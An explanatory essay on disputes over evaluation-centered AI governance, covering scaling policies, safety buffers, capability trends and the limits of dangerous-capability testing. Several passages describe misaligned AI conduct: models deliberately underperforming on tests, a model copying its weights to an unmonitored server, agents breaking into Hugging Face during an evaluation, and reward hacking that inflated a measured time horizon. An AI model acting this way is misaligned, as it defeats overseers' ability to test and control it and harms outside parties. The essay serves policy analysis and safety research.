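# What critics and defenders of evaluation-centered AI governance disagree about

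## What evaluation-centered governance is and what its critics dispute

Evaluation-centered governance is an approach to managing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence in which test results determine what safeguards, delays or restrictions apply to a model. Before a company releases a model or trains a more capable one, testers try to find out whether the model can do things that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. If it can, the company must strengthen its protections before going further, or stop. This obligation may come from the company's own policy or from a law.

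The approach took its present shape in 2023. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that designs such tests and was then called ARC Evals, described it in general terms, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first such company policy. The approach spread quickly. In *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, Painter (2025) says that up to twenty companies had promised at a summit in Seoul to write similar policies.

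Most critics accept testing itself but doubt that test results can justify the decisions these policies base on them. Their reasons sometimes conflict. Some want better tests, backed by law. Others think evaluation-centered governance gives developers an excuse to keep building systems that nobody should be building yet.

### From a threat to a decision

Evaluation-centered governance starts with a threat model, an account of who could use an AI system to do what harm, and how. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) uses biological weapons as an example. Someone with enough training in biology could probably build a dangerous weapon today, but few people have that training. A language model that guided a would-be terrorist through the laboratory protocols would make the expertise widely available.

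Testers turn this threat into a dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. They might give two groups of novices the same tasks, one group with the model and one with only a search engine, and compare the results. The developer has already set a capability threshold, a level of ability that requires stronger safeguards or a halt. In this case, the threshold might be the point at which the model lets a novice get further towards making a weapon than they could with a search engine alone.

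Once a model crosses that line, METR's example calls for two protections. The company should prevent anyone, including its own staff, from getting the model's help with a weapon, and can work towards that by training the model to refuse, monitoring its use or restricting access. It must also prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who has them can train the refusals away. If users can still get help with a weapon, the company keeps the model out of use, even internally. If the weights can still be stolen, it secures them as well as it can and builds no further models with such abilities until its security improves. A company that has both protections can release the model, and the same abilities will probably benefit medical research.

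An if-then commitment is a promise that if a model reaches a capability threshold, named measures must be in place before work continues. Developers collect these promises in a safety framework, a published policy on catastrophic risk. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and METR used the same name for all such frameworks, so most of the 2023 debate is about "RSPs". "Scaling" here means making models more capable by any method, including better tools, more training and more computing power. METR wanted a good framework to cover five things: the findings that would make further scaling unsafe, the protections needed, the procedures for catching early signs, the company's readiness to pause, and a way for outsiders to check that the company keeps its commitments.

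METR thought a framework might have to commit a developer to an indefinite pause if a model could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so speed the arrival of a model that could. Painter, METR's policy director, has come to see automated AI research as a more important turning point than a model's ability to copy itself across the internet, which featured in some early policies. A developer whose systems improve themselves can no longer be confident about what those systems will be unable to do.

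A model's failure on a test is much harder to interpret than its success. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an example from computer security. On a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of one common class of software flaw. Researchers on Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% of the flaws in a single attempt and all of them when it had several. The improvement came from better elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the best performance a model is capable of.

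Developers allow for such errors with a safety buffer, the gap between the test result that triggers action and the level they consider dangerous. They may also set out their reasoning in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe. According to Painter, the argument in early 2025 was in effect that models were safe because they could not yet do the dangerous thing, or could not do it reliably. Anthropic has since coined the term "zone of ambiguity" for the state in which tests cannot establish whether risk is low or high.

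Developers run many of these tests themselves. A third-party evaluator is a private or governmental organisation outside the developer that tests the developer's models or reviews its claims.

### Why conditional promises appealed in 2023

People who worked on AI risk in 2023 disagreed enormously about how large the risk was and how soon it would come. They had to settle that disagreement to agree on an immediate pause, but not to agree on a pause that depended on test results. People who think AI is extremely dangerous should expect the tests to trigger a halt, while those who think the fears are overblown should expect the tests never to do so and the commitment to be little burden. METR argued that both groups could therefore support the same policy, but added in parentheses, "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!"

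Holden Karnofsky, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, made the coalition argument most openly. Karnofsky put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers did not intend) above 10% if developers built such systems soon and on something like the current path, and would have preferred a global pause backed by regulation. But Karnofsky feared a partial pause. For instance, if a ban on large training runs let chips and algorithms keep improving, a burst of very fast progress might follow once the ban lapsed. Karnofsky thought agreement that *some* findings would justify stopping was both achievable and valuable. Karnofsky disclosed being married to Anthropic's president and having, through that marriage, a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

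Evan Hubinger, a research scientist at Anthropic who had helped draft its policy, argued that the strictest conditions are easiest to win while they apply only to models that do not yet exist, because companies and governments give up possible future value more readily than value they already hold. He also pressed advocates of a pause to say what would end it. He argued that any condition they had in mind could be written into a scaling policy, and that without one they were asking for a stop, which he thought unrealistic at the time.

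The other half of the reasoning was that company policies could lead to better law. In 2023 nobody knew in detail which tests a regulator should require, how often, or with what consequences. Companies could experiment quickly, and METR hoped that their experience, and the people who had gained it, would later help governments write better rules. Paul Christiano had supplied much of the idea's design and founded the research centre that housed METR at the time. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023), he expected the policies to make effective regulation more likely, partly because a published commitment gives outsiders something specific to criticize. Neither METR nor Christiano thought that voluntary commitments were enough, and METR reworded its page in October 2023 after readers worried that it seemed to present them as a substitute for regulation.

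That forecast has partly come true. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) examines how California is carrying out its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act a year after it passed. Lost Coast Outpost's *'Evaluators' Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the state's governor signed two further laws, one on standards for independent verification organisations and one creating a registry of evaluators, and nearly 30 countries backed a joint call for independent evaluations. These measures govern transparency and the standing of evaluators, but they do not specify a test result at which a developer must stop.

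Painter reports that if-then commitments also affect hiring inside the companies. Leaders without such a commitment tend to see the people who build models as essential to the business and the security team as a nice extra. A commitment helps them see that weak security might someday delay the next model, and they hire accordingly.

METR acknowledged weaknesses from the start. Cautious companies might slow down while reckless ones raced ahead, so it suggested an escape clause. In some scenarios, a developer might continue scaling if it judged the danger from its rivals unacceptably high, had exhausted other remedies, and told its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. METR also conceded that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught early signs of danger without constant false alarms.

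### What makes a disagreement a crux

A crux is a claim that would change a person's position if they changed their mind about it. Most disagreements are not about cruxes. Christiano's post contains one disagreement that is not a crux and one that is, or is close to it. Christiano doubted that "responsible scaling policy" was the right name, since a private company that imposes even a 1% risk of extinction is arguably not being responsible, but settling that question either way would not have changed Christiano's support for the policies. Christiano also wrote that evidence that voluntary policies made regulation harder would have brought "significant reservations". An opponent who wanted to change Christiano's mind would therefore have done better to argue about the effect on regulation than about the name.

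The same claim can be a crux for one person and a side issue for another. In the written dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt both thought the name "responsible scaling policies" suggests false things. That was a good part of Habryka's objection, but Greenblatt did not much mind.

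### The case as five premises

Put as a chain, the argument for letting test results govern decisions about AI runs as follows:

1. Dangerous capabilities arrive gradually enough to give warning.
2. Tests can recognise them in time.
3. Those who run and report the tests can be relied on.
4. Results change costly decisions.
5. No feasible alternative does better.

The premise about warning (1) is a claim about AI itself, and if it is false, even skilled testing can't make up for that. Developers look for precursors, which are lesser abilities they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the dangerous abilities may follow their precursors before the next test, or that a single advance may produce both at once.

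Recognition in time (2) is a claim about the craft of testing, and it can fail even where progress is smooth. Auditors now figure centrally in plans to rein in the most advanced AI, but the systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

Reliance on the testers (3) raises an old problem in auditing, that testers may not be independent of the companies whose products they test. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) observe that the companies that make and sell AI are also key players in designing and promoting the evaluations, which double as marketing. Outside evaluators need the developer's permission for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the two new laws on evaluators, told CalMatters that evaluators had said they had to be careful if they wanted companies "to let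 us back in".

The premise about costly decisions (4) holds only where a policy is a binding constraint, a rule that makes a developer act differently than it otherwise would. Publishing a score is not enough. A policy is binding if a company postpones a release for six weeks because of a test result, but not if the company only adds protections it had already planned to add. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy made this premise much harder to take for granted.

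Premise (5) concerns feasible alternatives to testing. These are mostly structural measures, rules that apply without any capability test, such as a cap on training compute, legal liability for harm, or a moratorium on new data centers. The premise compares testing with these alternatives, so someone who thinks testing works badly may still defend it because a global moratorium looks out of reach.

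Christiano guessed that a very good policy, effectively implemented, might cut the risk tenfold, which leaves room for failure in about one dangerous case in ten. If only two links, warning and recognition, could fail, and they failed independently, each would have to hold about 95% of the time, since 0.95 × 0.95 is roughly 0.9. If trust and follow-through could also fail, each of the four would have to hold about 97% of the time. If each held only 90% of the time, the risk would fall only about threefold. These figures are only a rough guide, because real failures would not be independent (a company in a hurry to release is also more likely to test carelessly). But they help explain why Christiano, who expected warning signs before a catastrophe, worried mainly about whether developers would adopt good policies and carry them out.

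### Where the parties stand

Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, reject the premises about warning and recognition. They argue that tests can establish a minimum for a model's capabilities but not a maximum, and that more thorough testing of the present kind will not fix this. They are less pessimistic about human misuse, because evaluators need only be better than the likely attackers at drawing out a model's abilities. A misaligned model is harder to evaluate because it might use abilities that the testers missed or deliberately do badly on tests. They conclude that evaluations should not be the main determinant of policy.

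Barnett and Thiergart would still keep the tests. They recommend audits by outsiders who have the same access as the developer's own staff, and conservative red lines that stop development until the company can make a principled case for safety. Their earlier *Declare and Justify* (2024) goes further, proposing that developers state and justify every assumption behind their evaluations and halt development if they cannot. This is still a kind of if-then rule, but it shifts the burden of proof to the developer.

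Critics who want immediate limits mainly dispute the claims that no feasible approach works better and that evaluation results will constrain developers. The campaign group ControlAI wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Habryka agreed with another critic, James Payor, that the phrase "responsible scaling" implies there is no reason to simply stop. Anthropic's first policy also left its requirements for the most dangerous models to be written later, a gap Habryka called an IOU. Greenblatt put the chance that Anthropic would fill in the tests and some of the safeguards within two years at about 60%, assuming its models had not yet reached the level below. Habryka roughly agreed with that number, but they differed over the other 40%, in which Habryka feared the policy would have won Anthropic its critics' goodwill and then come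 to nothing. Greenblatt's answer was to keep up the pressure and withhold full endorsement.

Even so, Habryka does not fit neatly in the stop-now camp. The dialogue contains a proposal for "Conditional Pause Commitments", in which companies would state the conditions under which they would stop and later resume. Greenblatt thought this was basically what RSPs were trying to be. Habryka's deeper doubt was about what would happen after a bad result. Habryka expected a lot of evidence that AI systems are misaligned to arrive within a few years, but said that people working to find it surprisingly often had no answer when asked what they would do next.

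Some critics, including the AI auditing researcher Stephen Casper, want evaluation to have enforceable consequences. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), in *The Law of Evaluation*, argue for evaluation that has a legal basis and continues through a system's life, in place of one-off technical tests. These critics accept most of the approach but find its present form too limited. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a 2026 post, starts from a similar observation and draws a much harsher conclusion. It describes evaluators as subordinates of the companies, dependent on them for access and useful to them as public relations. One reader replied that any law that really constrains AI companies will need a means of enforcement, which existing evaluators could supply. The reply seems right, but it defends the role evaluators could have under a future law and doesn't answer the complaint about their present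 position.

The defenders of 2023, some of whom have since changed their minds, did not hold all five premises with equal confidence either. Hubinger thought careful engineering could make tests of ability reliable, but said nobody yet knew what test would show that a model capable of takeover was safe, and wanted policies to explicitly leave that test unspecified. Greenblatt, who had defended the policies against Habryka, later wrote that companies probably would not pause on their own, so any hope for voluntary policies lay in building consensus or motivating work on safeguards. By early 2025 Painter was warning that, for almost every threat, it was becoming harder to argue that a model was safe because it lacked the ability to cause harm. Mixed views are common outside this circle too. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* treats outside assessment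 as sensible in principle, but warns that a badly built version could protect AI companies more than people.

Others besides Karnofsky and Hubinger also had something at stake. METR advises companies on the policies that create demand for tests like its own. According to Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, many prominent evaluation organisations share funders with the supposedly independent policy groups that promote evaluations, and Leicht expected opponents to exploit the link. Opponents had already used a conflict of interest against SB 1047, an earlier California AI bill. Dan Hendrycks helped to draft it while also involved with Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. He eventually resolved the conflict, but by Leicht's account it had arguably lost the bill a lot of support by then. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, September 2026) reported similar attacks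 on some third-party evaluators over their close ties to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement from which much of the early concern about AI catastrophe came.

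## How fast dangerous capabilities arrive

People who say that AI capabilities arrive suddenly may mean any of three things. Progress may be fast but smooth, so that each new model improves on the last by about as much as the trend predicts. A new model may land well above the trend, at a level that was expected several months later. Or an existing model may become much more capable because someone built better software around it.

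Dangerous capabilities can arrive quickly in different ways, which call for different remedies. If capabilities grow fast but smoothly, a developer can test more often and prepare further ahead. If a new model is far above the trend, any testing schedule can fail, although the developer at least knows there is a new model to examine. If the tools around an old model improve, there may be no new model to test, and people outside the developer may have built the tools.

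### How much warning is enough

A safety buffer should ensure that a developer learns of a danger while there is still time to act. How large it must be depends on the pace of progress, so it helps to measure everything in months of trend, where one month of trend is the progress that models usually make in a month. Warning comes early enough when

**safety buffer ≥ step between tested models + testing time + time to install safeguards**

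The terms are added together because the gap between the trigger and the danger has to be large enough for the worst case. Suppose the last model fell just short of the result that triggers action, so the developer carried on. The next model may then be a full step past the trigger before anyone tests it. The company also keeps improving and using its models while testers find out what the new one can do and engineers install protections.

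Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has a buffer of eight months. If a new model appears every three months, testing takes one month and safeguards take three, the total is seven months, which leaves one to spare. Shortening the buffer by a month, or lengthening any of the other three intervals by a month, would eliminate that margin.

| Case | Step | Testing | Safeguards | Total | Against a buffer of 8 |
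|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model lands on trend | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 1 to spare |
| Model lands 7 months ahead | 10 | 1 | 3 | 14 | 6 short |
| Pace of progress doubles | 6 | 2 | 6 | 14 | 6 short |
| Model lands 7 months ahead, and the developer halts all other work and use | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 2 short |

Doubling the pace of smooth growth reduces the safety margin as much as the seven-month jump does, because capability advances twice as far in the time it takes to test the model and install safeguards. Halting development recovers that time, but it can't undo the jump. In the last row, the model is already two months past the danger level when it arrives.

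Whether a sudden jump in dangerous capabilities is a disaster depends on who would do the harm. For human misuse, Barnett and Thiergart accept that a thorough test could still catch the dangerous model before release, and the developer could then withhold it, provided nobody steals it. But a model that might act against its makers could do harm before anyone tests the finished version.

The illustrative step and testing time are close to recent practice. METR published its summaries of pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 two to three months apart, on June 9, September 1 and November 9, 2026. METR had access to Mythos 5.1 for ten business days (METR 2026). Installation time is harder to estimate and surely varies. Training a model to refuse certain requests may take weeks, while securing a company's network against a foreign intelligence service probably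 takes much longer than three months.

### The trend itself

METR also produces the best-known measure of the trend, described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR gives AI agents over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays skilled people to attempt most of the same tasks while being timed. For each model, it fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the time a task takes a human. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is one half. The horizon measures task difficulty, not the model's working time, so a model with a two-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a human two hours.

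METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that, in the original data, this horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR updated its measurements in November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites The Information, the new figures show that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, progress that used to take eight months would take about four (8 × 3.6 ÷ 7 ≈ 4.1). A developer that sized its buffer by the old rate and needs seven months to respond would run out of time even if every model stayed on the new trend.

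METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons grow seems more reliable than its estimates of individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have had more skilled people attempt the harder tasks, an untested bias that could change the doubling time as well.

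Equal multiples on METR's scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A buffer defined as a doubling of the time horizon would therefore give more warning at some points on the scale than at others.

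When models have long time horizons, a jump in the measurement is hard to tell from noise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 about twelve, a gain that would have taken nearly nine months at the old rate. But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the true gain could have been anywhere from almost nothing to more than two years' worth of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best models would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, and by March thought the forecast much too conservative.

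These measurements also come mostly from work that a computer can mark. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the research group Epoch AI found an acceleration on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in those fields are easy to check automatically, so the fields are well suited to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that call for more judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one of these tasks was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' results useful.

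A program can check whether an exploit works, so a developer can train a model on thousands of hacking problems. Growing a pathogen takes slow laboratory work that no program can grade. Hacking ability will therefore probably arrive faster than biological ability, and it would make little sense to use a buffer of the same length for both.

The sharpest objection to the trend is that it does not match real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. Warning time depends on how fast capability grows, so a constant gap would not affect it. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied. If the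 same is true of dangerous tasks, developers have more time than the benchmarks suggest, though the evidence for slower growth is only four months of data from one company.

### When a model lands above the trend

The best-documented recent jump in a clearly dangerous capability came with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected organisations. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a software flaw, into one index. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the straight-line trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months.

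Even the low end of the range for Mythos Preview would break the buffer in the example, which has only one month to spare.

The jump in scores may reflect a jump in danger, because these benchmarks are closer to real harm than most. One of the newest, ExploitGym, tests whether the model can use each of 898 real flaws in widely used software, including the core of the Linux operating system, to run its own code, though with the standard security protections switched off. Another, ExploitBench, leaves them on and gives credit for each stage of control that the model gains over a browser component. In Anthropic's own tests on real software, Mythos Preview could also often write exploits that let an attacker run any code they liked, which earlier models could rarely do.

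The gain in *finding* flaws is much less clear. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, but Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. When the maintainers of curl, one of the world's most heavily audited pieces of software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

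An attacker needs both a flaw and a way to exploit it. If earlier models could already find flaws, exploitation was the missing part, and Mythos Preview improved most at exploitation. A jump mostly in that one skill is therefore not half as dangerous as a jump in both.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested whether the model could combine such skills. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

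In the same runs, average progress through the network rose by a little over a third, while complete takeovers went from none to three in ten. This can happen when an attack requires a long chain of steps. If an attack needs 20 steps and a model succeeds at each one 80% of the time, it completes the whole chain about once in a hundred tries (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01). At 96% per step, it completes the chain 44% of the time. Gradual improvement in the underlying skill can therefore give a new capability to an attacker who needs the whole chain. foxphilip, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, calls this sort of thing "a dangerous threshold effect". It is mildly encouraging for testers, since the number of steps completed would have given some warning of full takeovers.

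AISI's simulation had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network, but it could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that early users of such models still needed skilled people to direct them and check their work. So the danger did increase, but AISI's test doesn't show by how much for a bank or a power company.

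People disagree about whether Mythos Preview broke the trend or only revealed a faster one. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, then cut the figure to 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded even the faster estimate. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that the model fits the trend given its greater size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to build larger models is itself a break. That is still a jump for a buffer measured in months, but a less alarming one, because a developer knows when it is about to train a much larger model and can plan extra tests.

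Mythos 5, which followed in June, was only modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, though the tasks were too easy to show the model's limit. A large advance followed by a small one doesn't establish whether the faster pace will last.

Two other scores rose even more steeply in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test set in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. By November, Mowshowitz was reporting scores of 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 79% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 under the standard setup. The test doesn't measure a dangerous capability, but such a large rise in about eight months should worry anyone who argues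 that models are safe because they cannot do something at all.

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to useful work by giving AI agents real freelance projects and counting how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5. A project counts only if it meets the professional's standard, so some of this rise may come from small improvements to work that was already nearly good enough. Real workplaces can also be more demanding. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees.

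The index includes no tasks involving weapons or break-ins, so it can't directly show a jump in dangerous capabilities. But it suggests that models are getting better at finishing long jobs without help, an ability that many kinds of misuse would require.

### When the tools improve and the model does not

Stronger models' results still depend on the supporting software, as Project Naptime found with GPT-4 Turbo. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks on which the same model scores from about 20% to 80%, depending on the software around it. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 70.3% to 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Letting a model use more tokens (the fragments of text it reads and writes) has a similar effect. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens in its network simulation,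 and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

Such a gain helps a developer if its own testers make it first, because their test becomes more accurate. If outsiders make it after release, the danger grows without a new model to trigger an evaluation.

The warning condition then needs another term for how much tools improve while the model is in use. If a year of better tools adds the equivalent of four months of progress on the trend, the developer in the example goes from having one month to spare to being three months short. The developer could retest old models and withdraw any that had become dangerous, but that doesn't work once the weights are public or stolen. In a discussion of Christiano's 2023 post, one commenter worried that openly released models would keep improving through later training and tools.

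### Whether lesser abilities come first

Anthropic proposed a set of test results that would require it to adopt stricter safeguards. In a 2023 post, Christiano put the chance that these would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe at more than 90%. In the discussion that followed, Christiano said that testers didn't have to distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones reliably, as long as they had consistent standards that returned "unsafe" in over 90% of the cases that really were unsafe.

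A standard like that can tolerate false alarms, so it can trigger early. One participant who had helped draft the test method agreed with Christiano's estimate but stressed the details, such as counting a task as passed if the model succeeded only 10% of the time and spending about $1,000 of computing on each task. A model that fails nine times in ten is probably some way from being dangerous, so the low pass mark provides a buffer.

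Defenders can therefore concede that models improve in steps, since a large enough buffer absorbs them, just as the eight-month buffer absorbs a three-month step. Barnett and Thiergart note that the first versions of Anthropic's policy and Google DeepMind's framework discussed such buffers, and that OpenAI's framework relied on the same idea implicitly.

Critics object that nobody has shown that there is a buffer between precursor capabilities and dangerous ones. The buffer exists only if there are precursors that testers can measure and will detect in time. More frequent testing can help if the gap is smaller than expected, but not if a breakthrough in training or a better elicitation method produces the precursor and the dangerous capability at once. Developers also can't avoid the problem by tracking only how much computing power they use, because better algorithms can make models more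 capable without additional computing power.

The evidence from hacking so far favours Christiano. AISI has tested models' cyber abilities since 2023 with progressively harder exercises. Two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. In April 2026, Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level tasks and took over the simulated network. A developer that had treated the first expert-level success as its trigger would have had up to a year's warning of the first full takeover. That covers the seven months in the example, even though Mythos Preview performed above the trend.

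The right trigger is easier to choose in hindsight. Hacking also divides naturally into short exercises, and testers had been building harder ones for years. It is much less clear what an easy version of deceiving one's developers would be, or whether a model capable of deceiving them would show a tester the early stages. Barnett and Thiergart's argument is strongest when applied to deception, and the record in cybersecurity is weak evidence against it.

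The two sides also differ over how much risk of failure they can accept. Christiano could accept a one-in-ten chance of missing the danger, which is far too high for someone who wants tests as a guarantee. Better evidence about precursors would probably change Barnett and Thiergart's views more than Christiano's, because he worried more about what developers would do with a warning than about whether it would come.

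### Danger before release

Evaluations so far have mostly been timed to a model's release, which is too late for some threats. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a powerful misaligned model could cause a loss of control during training or while its developer used it internally, for example by getting around the company's security and copying its weights to an unmonitored server.

Testing can itself cause trouble. METR described, after an investigation in August, how OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A rule that applies only when a model is released does not protect against such accidents.

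Developers can shorten the step by testing unfinished versions of a model during training. Mythos Preview shows both the value and the risk of doing this. Some outside benchmark results came from an early version that was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability. The version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. On Epoch AI's index, the gap between the two versions would equal about four months of progress at the trend rate. A developer that tested the early version and assumed the result held for the later one would have used up half of an eight-month buffer without noticing.

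Internal use raises a further problem if the models speed up the research that produces their successors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually deep access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main estimate: capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and AI probably accounted for most of the speed-up. In the example, even a factor of 1.3 would fit nine months of progress at the earlier pace into seven months, one more than the buffer. A factor of three would fit in 21. METR could share its broad conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check METR's reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI.

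Anthropic's policy sets a threshold that is met when progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, plausibly because of AI. The company said in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as evidence that the company has already met it.

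Cotra also explains why doubling the pace of AI progress would take much more than twice the labour. Capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple model where the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up needs four to nine times the labour. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra roughly estimates that a doubling needs ten times the labour. Anthropic staff informally put their own gain at about twelvefold.

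If better models keep speeding up research, a fixed buffer will cover less calendar time. Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. Models did poorly when METR asked them to design evaluations, which is one reason to doubt that the feedback loop will run so freely. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely, though it was uncertain, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. It recorded that view on September 23 and published it on November 9. At twice the old pace, those seven weeks would bring about as much progress as three months did before.

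## Whether tests can show that a danger threshold has been crossed

A timely warning is useful only if the developer can interpret it. METR's example from 2023 posed a yes-or-no question, whether the model lets a novice get further towards a weapon than a search engine would. Testers can often answer this kind of question in hacking, where a program can check whether an exploit works, but they have struggled to in biology, partly because of general weaknesses in testing and partly because laboratory work is slow.

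### What a pass proves and what a failure proves

A working exploit shows that a model can write one, but a failed attempt does not set an upper bound on the model's ability. Testers have learned only that the model did not succeed with their prompts, tools and budget. To show that it cannot succeed, they would have to show that no other prompt, tool or round of training would have changed the result. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have drawn out a model's best performance. A model that narrowly fails at each part of a task may also learn what it lacks from a user's instructions and examples.

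Even under fixed conditions, a model that fails every trial of a task may still be able to do it occasionally. If it fails 50 trials out of 50, its true success rate could still be nearly 6%, at 95% confidence (0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, an attacker with ten tries would succeed at least once almost half the time.

Barnett and Thiergart's partial exception for human misuse depends on testers having an advantage over attackers. A developer can give its testers a version of the model without safety training, or train a copy for the dangerous task. An amateur using the public product can do neither. This advantage disappears if someone steals or publishes the weights, and it may not be enough against a government with its own specialists. Barnett and Thiergart also doubt that current tests are thorough enough to use this advantage. But if the feared attacker is an amateur, and testers make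 a serious effort but can't get the model to do the dangerous task, their failure is decent evidence of safety.

A pass can also mislead, because the model may have seen the answers in its training data or exploited a flaw in the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites METR's test of GPT-5.4, in which the model's successes at first implied a time horizon of about 13 hours. When METR's reviewers discounted the successes that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

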